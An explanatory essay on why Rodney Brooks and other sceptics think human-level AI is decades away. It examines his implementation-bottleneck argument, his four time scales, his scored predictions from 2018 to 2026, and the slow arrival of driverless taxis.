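# Why some experts doubt that human-level AI is near: ideas, implementation and forecasts

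## The claim that ideas are easy and implementation is hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers count only work that a person could do at a computer, some add physical skill, and some define AGI by its economic effect, as machines that could do most paid jobs. Two people may therefore give different dates for AGI because they define it differently.

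Forecasts of AGI are usually given as medians. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2150, the median is 2045, but the average is 2066 because the one very late answer raises the average without affecting the median. A single forecaster's median is the year by which she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Someone with a median of 2050 can still take AGI by 2035 seriously. So "AGI is decades away" can mean that the median is far off or, much more strongly, that early dates deserve hardly any probability.

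Some experts in AI and robotics think AGI is many decades away, and part of their argument is about technology in general more than intelligence. They argue that people come up with ideas easily, but that turning an idea into a working, widely used system takes far longer and determines the pace of progress. This claim is called the implementation bottleneck here. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had by then worked in AI for over forty years, stated it plainly on 1 January 2018 in a blog post that introduced a list of dated predictions running to 2050.

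### How Brooks dates a technology

Brooks wrote that having ideas is easy, making them real is hard, and deploying them at scale is harder still. He had noticed that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. The argument depends on the difference between a demonstration, which shows that a system works once or under chosen conditions, and deployment at scale, which is routine use by many customers, with the supply, support and regulation this requires.

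Brooks judges when a technology will arrive by how far it has already come. If nobody has shown it even in a laboratory, he puts it "a long, long way off", even if the physics allows it. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If people already use versions of it at scale and the remaining work is mostly evolutionary, it may happen before too long, unless customers turn out not to want it. He gives no number of years for these levels, so the test ranks technologies but leaves the dates to judgement.

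Brooks's easy cases are electric cars and reusable rockets. Manufacturers have mass-produced cars for over a century, so a company that wants to sell electric ones can use existing brakes, windscreen wipers, seats and steering with little change, and draw on people who know how to make them. Brooks says reusable rockets also rely on old technology, though they look more revolutionary. Germany built 5,200 V-2 rockets, with liquid fuel and high-flow pumps, in two years during the Second World War. Engineers in the 1950s landed a test rig softly on jet thrust, and the crewed Moon landings did the same with a rocket engine. The grid-shaped fins that steer a returning Falcon rocket go back to Soviet theory of the 1950s. Brooks says the work was not trivial, but most of the problems that would come up had known solutions.

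Brooks's example of a hard idea to implement is Hyperloop, a scheme to shoot passenger capsules through long tubes at hundreds of miles an hour. Nearly every part of it was new. Developers would have to seal the capsules and supply them with air, work out what to do when one stops a hundred miles from the nearest station, keep the tube aligned while the ground shifts a centimetre or so a year, and find an insurer. As of 2018 nobody had demonstrated these things, and Brooks added that nobody had even listed them all. He predicted no regular passenger service before 2050.

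He makes a similar point about nuclear fusion. The Sun runs on it and the first full-scale fusion bomb went off in 1952, but he doubted that many people would believe any date for practical fusion power. The human brain likewise proves that general intelligence is physically possible but gives little guidance on how to build AGI.

The two easy technologies have since spread at different rates. Falcon 9, the rocket of the American company SpaceX, had flown 46 times when Brooks wrote and 582 times eight years later. Brooks (2026) admits in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he did not foresee this growth of 38% a year. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, according to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and the government has withdrawn the subsidies that helped to sell them. Both technologies work, but SpaceX was its own customer for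 about half the launches, mainly to put up its Starlink internet satellites, while electric cars depend on millions of separate buyers. On this small sample, Brooks's test is a fair guide to whether engineers will get something to work, but a much weaker guide to how fast it will spread.

Hyperloop has gone roughly as he expected. Hyperloop One, the best-funded of the American ventures, carried passengers on a test track in late 2020 at up to 172 km/h, according to Daily Hive's *Hyperloop One, the 700 km/hr tube transport solution, will shut down*. That was about a quarter of the 700 km/h in the headline. The company had raised $450 million and shifted its focus to cargo before it closed. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that nobody had built a large-scale hyperloop. Rollingstock World (2026) reported that two European developers, Hardt in the Netherlands and Zeleros in Spain, went out of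 business in 2026.

Brooks now writes that all the companies formed to commercialise hyperloop have shut down, which is an overstatement. Bits&Chips, reporting on Hardt's bankruptcy, named Swisspod as a firm still developing both capsules and tubes, and later ran a headline about new funding for a Hardt restart. Rollingstock World reports that the most active projects are in India and China. None of this undermines his prediction about passenger service. Hyperloop moved from "never shown" to "prototype only" with the 2020 run and has not advanced since.

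### A finished technology that spread slowly

Brooks's favourite example of slow adoption, the switch from the internet protocol IPv4 to IPv6, involves no such invention. Every device on the internet needs an address. IPv4, the original protocol, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that this would not be enough. They wrote IPv6, which uses 128-bit addresses, and published the specification in December 1995. Officials then set one target date after another for the changeover. In 2014, by Brooks's account, 99% of traffic still ran on IPv4, and at the end of 2017 the IPv6 share of various kinds of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%. By his own rules of thumb, he would have expected universal use by about 2010.

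More than thirty years after IPv6 was specified, the changeover to it is about half done. On 28 March 2026 the share of users who reached Google over IPv6 passed 50% for the first time, at 50.10% (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). But APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, weights its samples by each country's number of internet users and gets 42% (APNIC, *Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026). Huston (2025), in *What's going on with IPv6?*, recalls that in the early nineties nobody could conceive of a transition longer than five years, and he projects the present trend to 2045.

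Brooks was not quite right when he wrote that no technical obstacle held IPv6 back. IPv6 is not backward compatible with IPv4, so operators had to run the two side by side (APNIC, 2025). The engineers knew from the start that this would be a difficulty, and they looked for a protocol that could accommodate IPv4 unchanged but did not find one. Meanwhile, operators found ways to let many devices share one IPv4 address, and the internet kept working after the pool of free addresses ran out more than a decade ago.

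IPv6 adoption varies widely between countries, from 73% in France and 72% in India to 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. APNIC's explanation is mostly commercial. Older providers had paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted a return on it, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio could save money by starting with IPv6. In 2018, a reader asked Brooks why his forecasts left no room for a change as large as the one mobile phones had brought. He answered that phones grew up alongside the existing infrastructure, so nobody had to give anything up, whereas driverless cars would compete for limited street space. But IPv6 also grew up alongside existing infrastructure, and it still spread slowly. It seems to matter at least as much whether whoever pays for the change benefits immediately. Some uses of AI, such as a programmer's assistant, easily meet that condition. Others, such as reorganising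 a whole firm around AI, may be more like IPv6.

### Four time scales

Brooks expressed his argument in years in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, dated 1 August 2026. He complains that people jump between processes that run at very different speeds, and so mistake the pace of research news or publicity for the pace at which the world changes.

| Time scale | Length, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
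|---|---|---|
| New research ideas | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model neuron in 1943, victory over older methods of labelling images in 2012 |
| Hype | No fixed length | "AI agents": on no San Francisco bus in mid-2025, in nearly every AI advertisement on the buses a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, a free operating system: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
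| Change in the whole economy | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale | Household electricity, container shipping |

Brooks's figures are an experienced engineer's rules of thumb, and he chose the examples himself. Some of the end points are debatable. Microsoft sold the main competitor to Linux and had good reason to be among the last to adopt it, so 2012 is a late date to pick. Falcon 9 is complex hardware, and it went from its first flights to hundreds of launches in about sixteen years. Neural networks, by contrast, took nearly seventy years to complete a stage for which Brooks allows ten to twenty. Because the spread is so wide, the table is more useful as a warning against two-year promises than for distinguishing a fifteen-year wait from a forty-year one.

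In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls a case from his own career in which implementation took far longer than the idea. At a conference in March 1985, he and a pair of researchers from Toulouse each presented the same technique for robots that make maps. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves, but when it recognises a place it has been before, it can correct that estimate and all the earlier ones. The two groups had the idea independently, which is decent evidence that ideas come easily. A better statistical method followed within a year. Hundreds of people then worked on the technique for twenty years, and it still did not work well with cameras. Cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers were producing for deep learning, finally made it practical at large scale. Because a development outside the field ended the delay, nobody in 1985 could have predicted that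 date from the difficulty of the mapping problem.

In the August essay, Brooks writes that once a technology is solid in the laboratory, there is often a gold rush, in which major new tweaks on essentially the same idea arrive every six months or so. This remark matters more for AGI than any row of the table because, by his own account, a system's capability can improve very quickly even while its deployment is very slow.

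### Three claims in one argument

It is easy to hear one argument in all this where there are three claims:

- (a) Building a working system takes a long time.
- (b) Spreading a working system takes a long time.
- (c) Human-level AI is therefore decades away.

The histories of IPv6 and Linux are evidence that new technologies spread slowly. They have almost no bearing on when AGI will exist, because a machine can reach human level in one company's data centre years before most firms have any use for it. Someone can therefore expect AGI in five years and a transformed economy in fifty without contradiction. Slow spread would delay AGI itself only if AGI is defined in economic terms, as machines doing most jobs. It would still affect when AGI changes people's lives, which many people care about more.

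Slow implementation affects when AGI might arrive, but it does not settle the date either, because the date also depends on when implementation began. The paper behind large language models (LLMs, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT) appeared in June 2017. If AGI needs only that idea and its refinements, Brooks's ten to twenty years would end between 2027 and 2037, and we would now be in his gold rush phase. In that case, the four time scales would give no reason to doubt an early date.

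Slow implementation implies that AGI is decades away only if other premises also hold. One is that AGI needs an idea that nobody has yet had or developed very far. Another is that the work will proceed at about the same speed as similar work in the past. A third is that AGI must wait for slow progress in robot hardware, which is true only if the definition includes physical abilities. Brooks's did in 2018, when he spoke of human-level intelligence together with human-level physical capability.

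Brooks thinks AI still lacks the ideas it needs to reach human level. In 2018 he put it at less than 1% of the way there, with no real ideas for getting to 5%, though he admitted that he had made the percentages up. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, his essay of about 2020, compares AI to flight. Deep learning did for AI what a light, powerful engine did for the aeroplane, and he expects the result to change the world as aeroplanes did. But he likens reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which a hundred years of improvements to aeroplanes would not achieve, because it takes rockets, which work on other principles. He adds that today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit from a planet twice the diameter of the Earth, and that we may face a similar barrier with intelligence without knowing it.

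The analogy states the view well but gives it little support, and Brooks himself says he held the belief before he found the analogy. If we do not know how hard the problem is, we can neither promise an early solution nor exclude one, so a wide range of dates is reasonable. Brooks draws the narrower conclusion that human-level AI will stay out of reach for "a long, long time". A reader of the essay also objected that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon, whereas there are plenty of useful partial systems between present AI and a human mind, and researchers could learn from each of them.

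His own record gives another reason for caution. When he wrote in 2018 that the field had no ideas for getting to 5%, the LLM paper had been out for about six months. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would grow out of work already in print, but he did not foresee that it would be LLMs. People disagree about whether LLMs take AI past his 5%. Still, even a well-informed sceptic can overlook an important idea that has already been published, which makes it hard to be confident that the decisive one is still missing.

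### Could AI speed up its own implementation?

The remaining premise is about speed. People did the engineering in every case in Brooks's collection, but AI systems can themselves write software, search for faults and answer customers' questions. Progress in AI, including the extreme case of AI that does AI research, might therefore shorten the work of building and installing the next AI system. If so, past delays are a poor guide to future ones.

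How much this would help depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a technology would take T years to build and deploy, and AI does a fraction p of that work s times as fast. The new total is T × (1 − p + p/s). With twenty years, half the work and a tenfold speed-up, the total falls to eleven years, and even an infinite speed-up of that half would leave ten. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work tenfold, the total is under four years. The disagreement is therefore more about how much of the remaining time goes on things that greater intelligence can't shorten than about how intelligent AI will become. Factories take time to build, safety records take time to accumulate, and better software won't make a city council quicker to take road space from one group and give it to another.

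Brooks has answered a related argument. A reader commented under the August 2026 essay that cycles were getting shorter, so a change that took the car fifty years might take generative AI ten. Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", that people had made it about all the technologies he had listed, and that nothing supported it except the wish to live at a special moment. This is a sensible starting assumption. Enthusiasts have said the same thing many times and have mostly been wrong, and computers have helped engineers design later computers for decades, so the history he relies on already includes some self-acceleration. But the reader claimed only that cycles were shortening, while the argument from self-acceleration offers a mechanism. Earlier mistaken predictions don't show that this mechanism is weak, which is what an answer to the argument would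 need to show.

In an interview published by Econlib (2018), Brooks also complains that his opponents answer every objection by saying the AI will be powerful enough to get round it. No evidence could count against such a claim, and every technology so far has had limits. This is a fair objection to the idea of unlimited power, but a tenfold speed-up of software work is much more modest. His remarks in *The Myth Buster*, an account of his views on AI hype, are more relevant. He says that many trends that look exponential level off, especially in the physical world, and that engineers might double the efficiency of a robot that lifts things but cannot keep doubling it. This is a reason to think p is small for robots, but it leaves open how large p is for software, where much of the work towards a purely cognitive AGI takes place.

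The claim could be tested by measuring how long it takes to build AI systems and for their use to spread. Better benchmark scores would not settle it, because Brooks already allows for a gold rush of rapid improvements, and neither would more demonstrations. To study building, researchers could measure the time from a research idea to a system that works reliably without its inventors present, comparing groups that rely heavily on AI with similar groups that do not. If the groups using AI write far more code but finish reliable systems no sooner, implementation is still the bottleneck. To study spread, researchers could compare successive products over the same stage, such as the years from first sale to routine use in half of the firms that could benefit, and count the hours of human support each installation still needs.

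An AI company that uses its own system to build the next one has no customers to persuade, just as SpaceX had none when it launched its own satellites. AI development could well speed up a great deal inside a few such companies while hospitals, factories and city streets kept changing at the old rate. Brooks would then be right about deployment, but AGI would arrive sooner than he predicts.

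## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions, 2018 to 2026

In January 2018, Brooks published three tables of dated predictions, one on self-driving, electric and flying cars, one on robotics and AI, and one on human space travel. He promised to score them every 1 January until 2050, when he will be 95. He complained that pundits of all kinds were making wild predictions without having to answer for them, and he wanted people to be able to hold him to his.

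He used three labels:

- NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before 2028.
- BY 2028 means that it will happen by the end of 2028.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 1 January 2050.

Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, forming a window. Once Brooks can judge a date, he colours it to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2025 he added a verdict, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened well before his date but, in his view, is not what companies had promised.

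### The score in 2026

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". The columnist Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, thought they had held up very well. They compare well with the car industry's predictions. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none has come true.

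In his "House Cleaning" post of mid-2026, Brooks closed seven more dates early:

- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities (NET 2028)
- a ban on human-driven cars in a sizeable part of a major city (NET 2027)
- electric cars reaching 30% of US car sales (NET 2027)
- a robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks (NET 2028)
- a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door (NET 2028)
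- regular orbital flights for paying customers (NET 2027)
- suborbital tourist flights more than once a week (BY 2026)

The first six predictions will probably prove correct. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, served five US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty and prove Brooks wrong. The last prediction is wrong, because Virgin Galactic has not flown since June 2024 and its only competitor, Blue Origin, announced a two-year pause in January 2026. Brooks introduces both spaceflight entries as correct, but concedes a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic about this one. That leaves 19 dates open, five of them NIML and none due before 2030.

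The dates in the 2026 tables match those of 2018 with one exception. For the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, the original post and *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) both give a date of no earlier than 2022. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) gives no earlier than 2021, and the 2026 tables repeat it. Brooks says he has never changed the text of his predictions, so this is probably a copying error. It doesn't affect his score, because no service that he would accept had opened when he marked the prediction correct on 1 January 2022. A stricter critic might count the Waymo service that opened to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020, with remote overseers but nobody at the wheel. The prediction would then be wrong with either date.

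### Hits and misses in AI and robotics

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts to run stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right |
| Venture capitalists see that a start-up needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right (LLMs, in 2023) |
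| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic about deployment |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, products NET 2030 and NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration by January 2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Right, closed early |

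Whether Brooks was right about the "next big thing" depends on what "beyond deep learning" means. In January 2021 he saw no candidate, and he called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, an overhyped stupidity. A year later he named three candidates, including transformers, the design behind LLMs, though he thought language models were less important than people imagined. All three derived from deep learning, and he said he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if the field produced nothing else. ChatGPT caught the public's attention in December 2022, and in January 2024 he scored the prediction as right, although by his own standard of two years before he should have marked himself down.

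The comments under the original post provide a better case for counting the prediction as a hit. A reader called Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed, and explained that he expected the hype around it to burst and a new "poster child" for AI to take its place within a few years. On that reading LLMs are a fair hit, but the prediction is then about fashion in AI, which changes often. Brooks says that there has always been a next big thing, and that neural networks alone have been it three times. A five-year window for the next one was not very demanding, and he admits that he was lucky with the date.

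The prediction about the press is weaker still. Brooks counted it as met because some outlets, including *The Economist*, had accepted that deep learning was oversold, although he found that most coverage was still hype. A technology can be oversold without its era being over, and deep learning's era was not over, since LLMs are a form of deep learning.

Brooks graded his prediction about a conversational agent harshly. By January 2024 he granted that ChatGPT did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no memory that it could update beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he still marked the prediction as too optimistic, and now described the goal as an agent that talks as if it understands people's emotions and expectations, a higher bar than the one he set in 2018. A lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct, so his habit of raising the bar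 is not simply self-serving. He also suggests that such an agent might have arrived on time if LLMs had not appeared, which nobody can check.

Brooks's forecasts for machines that must handle the physical world have so far mostly been too optimistic, while the largest surprise in AI was software. Amazon's Astro, a small wheeled robot, impressed him in 2021 because it could map an unfamiliar house within minutes, but it could not handle steps. In January 2026 he knew of no home robot, even in a laboratory, that could cope with clutter and a single step. In mid-2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could repeatedly do even one task in caring for the elderly, such as helping a person out of bed. He had expected an ageing population to bring more funding for the basic research, but it did not.

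### The rocket he did not predict

Brooks says the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, about which he had made no prediction, surprised him most. The 38% a year he reports is growth in the cumulative total of launches, which rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. The correct figure is about 37%, from (582/46)^(1/8) − 1. Growth in a cumulative total is a poor measure of acceleration. A constant 67 launches a year would have given the same percentage.

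Falcon 9 deployment did speed up. SpaceX first flew the rocket in June 2010 and took ten years to reach 26 launches in a year. By January 2026 it was launching more than three a week, about six times the 2020 rate, which is very fast growth for complex hardware. All attempts to land the first stage were succeeding, and a typical first stage flew more than 20 times, so SpaceX did not need to build a new one for each flight. V-2 launches increased even faster, with 3,172 fired at targets in the last eight months of the war, and the V-2 also had a single determined user rather than a market. SpaceX has not matched this with Starship, a much larger rocket meant to be fully reusable, which had made eleven test flights by January 2026 without putting anything into orbit. The contrast fits Brooks's rule that engineers get evolutionary designs to work sooner than new ones.

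Falcon 9 also shows that Brooks's scorecard can miss fast-moving developments. His tables consist mostly of things he thought would not happen soon, so a development he never considered cannot count against him. The scorecard also leaves out his undated remarks. Hiltzik reports that in January 2024 Brooks warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be just around the corner. Two years later Brooks wrote that hype about AI and robotics was at its peak.

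### How much credit does "not yet" deserve?

Of the 53 dates in the 2018 tables, 36 are NET (no earlier than) and six are NIML (not in my lifetime), so about four-fifths are predictions that something will not happen before a certain time. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner. If the first robot carer arrives in 2070, NET 2028 will have been right, but so would NET 2019.

A forecaster who knew nothing about robots and answered "not yet" to every question would give the same answers as Brooks on the NET and NIML dates, and get the same score. Brooks has closed 25 of these dates. By his own account, the one about venture capitalists failed, and another, about taxis, is in dispute, so both forecasters get 23 or 24 out of 25.

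Brooks and the rival differ only on predictions that fail if the event comes late. Brooks has closed nine of these, eight labelled BY and the plain "2025" for conversational agents. He got six right, while the rival would have said no to all nine and got three right. But Brooks's six include "academic rumblings" about the limits of deep learning BY 2017, which had already happened when he made the prediction, and two predictions about what the press would say. The other three are the arrival of the next big thing in AI, a private suborbital flight with people aboard by the end of 2018, and a crewed orbital launch on an American rocket by 2021. He expected three events too soon, namely the conversational agent, weekly suborbital tourism, and a second American company reaching orbit with a crew by 2022, which Boeing did in 2024. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that he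 knows more than the rival and errs towards optimism.

Brooks is inconsistent about what a NET date means. He treats it as a lower limit when he scores it as right, but as an estimate of when the event would happen when he says he was too optimistic about Mars or care robots. In mid-2026 he wrote that his NET dates for home-robot products were "in real danger" because nobody had a laboratory version, although a delay cannot make a lower limit wrong. He acknowledges this about his Mars dates, 2032 and 2036, which he now finds wildly optimistic but expects to mark "not wrong". Nearly all his dates are correct if read as limits, but limits give little information about timing, and many of the dates are wrong if read as estimates.

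Probabilities would make a better test, as the user sinuhe69 suggested in calvinfo's Hacker News thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probabilities. For N claims it is (1/N) × Σ(p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster makes twenty claims that something will happen by a given date, and two come true.

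| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 70% for every claim | 0.45 |
| Always "not yet" | 0% for every claim | 0.10 |
| Knows how rarely such claims come true | 10% for every claim | 0.09 |
| Picks the right two | 60% for the two that come true, 5% for the rest | 0.018 |
| Picks the wrong two | 60% for two that fail, 5% for the rest | 0.128 |

A forecaster who always says "not yet" is right eighteen times out of twenty and easily beats the enthusiast. Each of her two errors adds 1 point, so her average penalty is 2/20 = 0.10. A forecaster who gives the two exceptions a 60% chance and everything else 5% does more than five times better, with (2 × 0.4² + 18 × 0.05²)/20 = 0.018. If she gives the 60% to the wrong two, she does worse than the forecaster who always says "not yet".

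Nobody can calculate Brooks's own Brier score because he gave no probabilities. If "no earlier than" (NET) a date means a 0% chance before it, his score on those dates is the same as the rival's. This limits what we can learn about AGI from his record. The record is good evidence that enthusiasts promise too much too soon, and it was useful to say so in 2018, when many people believed the promises. But AGI might be an exception, and the record contains little evidence that Brooks can spot exceptions in advance.

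### Who moved the goalposts?

Brooks scores his own predictions, and some readers think he does so unfairly. In the 2026 thread, a reader called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering", arguing that the original predictions were clear but Brooks added conditions when he judged them. Brooks would not count Waymo as self-driving because people sometimes help the cars remotely. He also would not count small four-legged robots as home robots because they are unsafe around children and can only scramble about, although the 2018 text doesn't mention safety or usefulness. In an earlier thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a reader complained that the standard for self-driving was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it.

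Brooks's defence is that the companies changed the definitions first, which is convincing for flying cars. In 2018 he wrote that a flying car must be able to drive anywhere a car can, and that a person with a few hours' training and no pilot's licence must be able to take it on a 100-mile journey. He has kept to those conditions, while companies now use the phrase for electric multi-rotor helicopters, most of which cannot move along the ground.

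Brooks was less exact about taxis in 2018, when he wrote "driverless" without mentioning remote staff. But in January 2019, well before Waymo opened to the public in Chandler, he added that this meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". One reply to bhelkey pointed out that the official figures on how often a human takes over leave out remote help, and that the companies do not publish how often they give it. Bhelkey had not known this, and agreed that a car needing help every ten or twenty minutes would not qualify.

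The entry most open to challenge predicts a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He declined to call the prediction a miss because there were humans in the loop and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. Yet in the same post he relaxed his rule for the fifty cities and agreed to count services with remote operators, which was generous because it made that prediction easier to refute. If he applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 entry, the limits on drop-off points would be the only reason not to call it a clear error. Those limits are a real shortcoming. Brooks reported in August 2026 that a Waymo had left him somewhere other than his house after he spent more than twenty minutes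 with customer support. By mid-2026 he had stopped listing the entry as open.

He could make a stronger defence from his own 2018 post, where he wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were about "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), he still thought self-driving taxis were decades away from profitability. He set profit as a condition in advance, and an outsider could check it. Whether today's taxis really drive themselves is a separate question, but the dispute would be much smaller if someone else had scored his predictions. A reader in the 2025 thread recommended this and suggested a public forecasting platform.

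Brooks has also questioned whether he deserves credit for some of his correct predictions. He predicted that freeways would have no lanes reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no profitable garage where cars park themselves would open before 2023, but in January 2022 he pointed out that nobody was working on either. A year earlier, he had refused to let more optimistic forecasters blame Covid for their missed dates, because he had assumed in his own predictions that unexpected events matter more than other forecasters expect.

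### Five predictions for 2026 to 2035

Brooks posted five new predictions on social media on 26 March 2025 and repeated them on his blog about three weeks later. They say what will or will not happen in the ten years to 1 January 2036, without separate dates:

1. **Quantum computers.** The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly, for special classes of problem, and will matter for materials and physics. They will not be general computers in quantum form.
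2. **Self-driving cars.** Only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether these succeed in the US. The key measure will be how often humans intervene, because profit depends on it.
3. **Humanoid robots.** The dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" beside human hands. Walking humanoids will be too unsafe to have near people unless someone invents new types of mechanical system.
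4. **Neural computation.** Academics will explore artificial neurons well beyond the simple type, dating from 1960, that today's networks use. Several candidates will emerge but no clear winner.
5. **LLMs.** Good deployments will depend on models that can explain which data led to which output. Developers will surround the models with mechanisms that keep them boxed in, and they will compete over those mechanisms.

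Brooks's evidence for the first contains an error. He wrote that the largest number a quantum computer had factored by late 2024 had 35 bits, which would put it in the billions. A reader in the 2026 thread looked up the paper he cited and found that the number was at most 35. The correction makes progress since 2001, when IBM factored 15, look far slower than Brooks said, which supports his argument. But the reader warned that factoring is the wrong measure of progress until engineers have solved error correction.

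Most of the five predictions will be harder to score than the 2018 tables. Brooks does not say how clumsy a robot hand must be to count as pathetic, or how many LLM deployments would have to succeed without explanations of their outputs to prove him wrong. The prediction about self-driving cars is specific enough to be proved wrong. He says of companies other than Waymo and Zoox that "No one else matters", so a large and profitable driverless service in the US from one of those others, such as Tesla, before 2036 would refute it.

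## Driverless taxis

Brooks and his readers disagree about whether Waymo's taxis count as driverless, but nobody disputes that they took a long time to arrive. An engineer showed in 1987 that a computer could drive a van along a motorway. Waymo first offered the public taxis without drivers in 2020, 33 years later. Regulators now collect figures on rides, crashes and breakdowns, so the taxis are one of the best-documented cases of the implementation bottleneck.

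### From one van to fourteen cities

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a five-tonne Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and it steered itself along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 km/h. In November 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held its Urban Challenge on a disused air base in California. Eleven driverless cars started a 60-mile course with junctions and other traffic, and six finished. Google hired several of the competition's engineers and in 2009 began its own project, which later became Waymo.

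Carmakers then expected the remaining engineering to take a few years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in taxi service by 2021. General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. Neither company met its deadline. Google's project gave a blind man a ride alone through Austin in 2015, and Waymo began testing near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2017, but it didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020.

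General Motors came closest to catching up, through its subsidiary Cruise. In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise to sell rides in San Francisco round the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging. General Motors closed the service in December 2024.

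Waymo has grown quickly since. It had 1,500 cars in May 2025, according to Brooks. In February 2026 it had 3,000 and was giving over 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). By May it was giving 500,000 rides a week and aiming for a million by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), and expanded further within a single week of October (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

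Waymo's own figures can be checked against California's official count. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The monthly figure was already over a million a year earlier, so rides in California, Waymo's largest market, grew by at most about half. The cars carried no passengers for nearly half the miles they drove there.

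The American competitors are far behind. Zoox runs vehicles with no steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, but in mid-2026 Brooks still did not regard the San Francisco service as really open to the public. He wrote that every Tesla taxi had an employee inside or in a car following it. The nearest rival by volume is the Chinese internet company Baidu, which reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or nearly 240,000 a week.

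### The long tail and the cost of another nine

Most driving is routine, and a computer that can follow a lane and keep its distance can do most of it. To run without human help, a system must also handle the long tail of many rare situations. In November 2025, for example, a lorry was unloading a pallet outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out behind. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked towards it until it stopped or backed away. He thinks a person at Waymo eventually told it to turn round.

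Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine means ten times fewer failures. An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of each nine rises. Suppose a car cannot yet handle:

- 10 kinds of situation that each occur once every 1,000 miles
- 100 kinds that each occur once every 100,000 miles
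- 1,000 kinds that each occur once every 10 million miles

The car fails about once every 90 miles. If engineers solve the first ten problems, it fails once every 900 miles. To reach 10,000 miles between failures, they have to solve a hundred more problems, and they must drive a hundred times as far to meet each of them once. The next improvement requires solving a thousand problems and driving a hundred times as far again. Waymo took from 2009 to October 2018 to drive its first ten million test miles on public roads, and over that distance it would have met each of the rarest problems about once.

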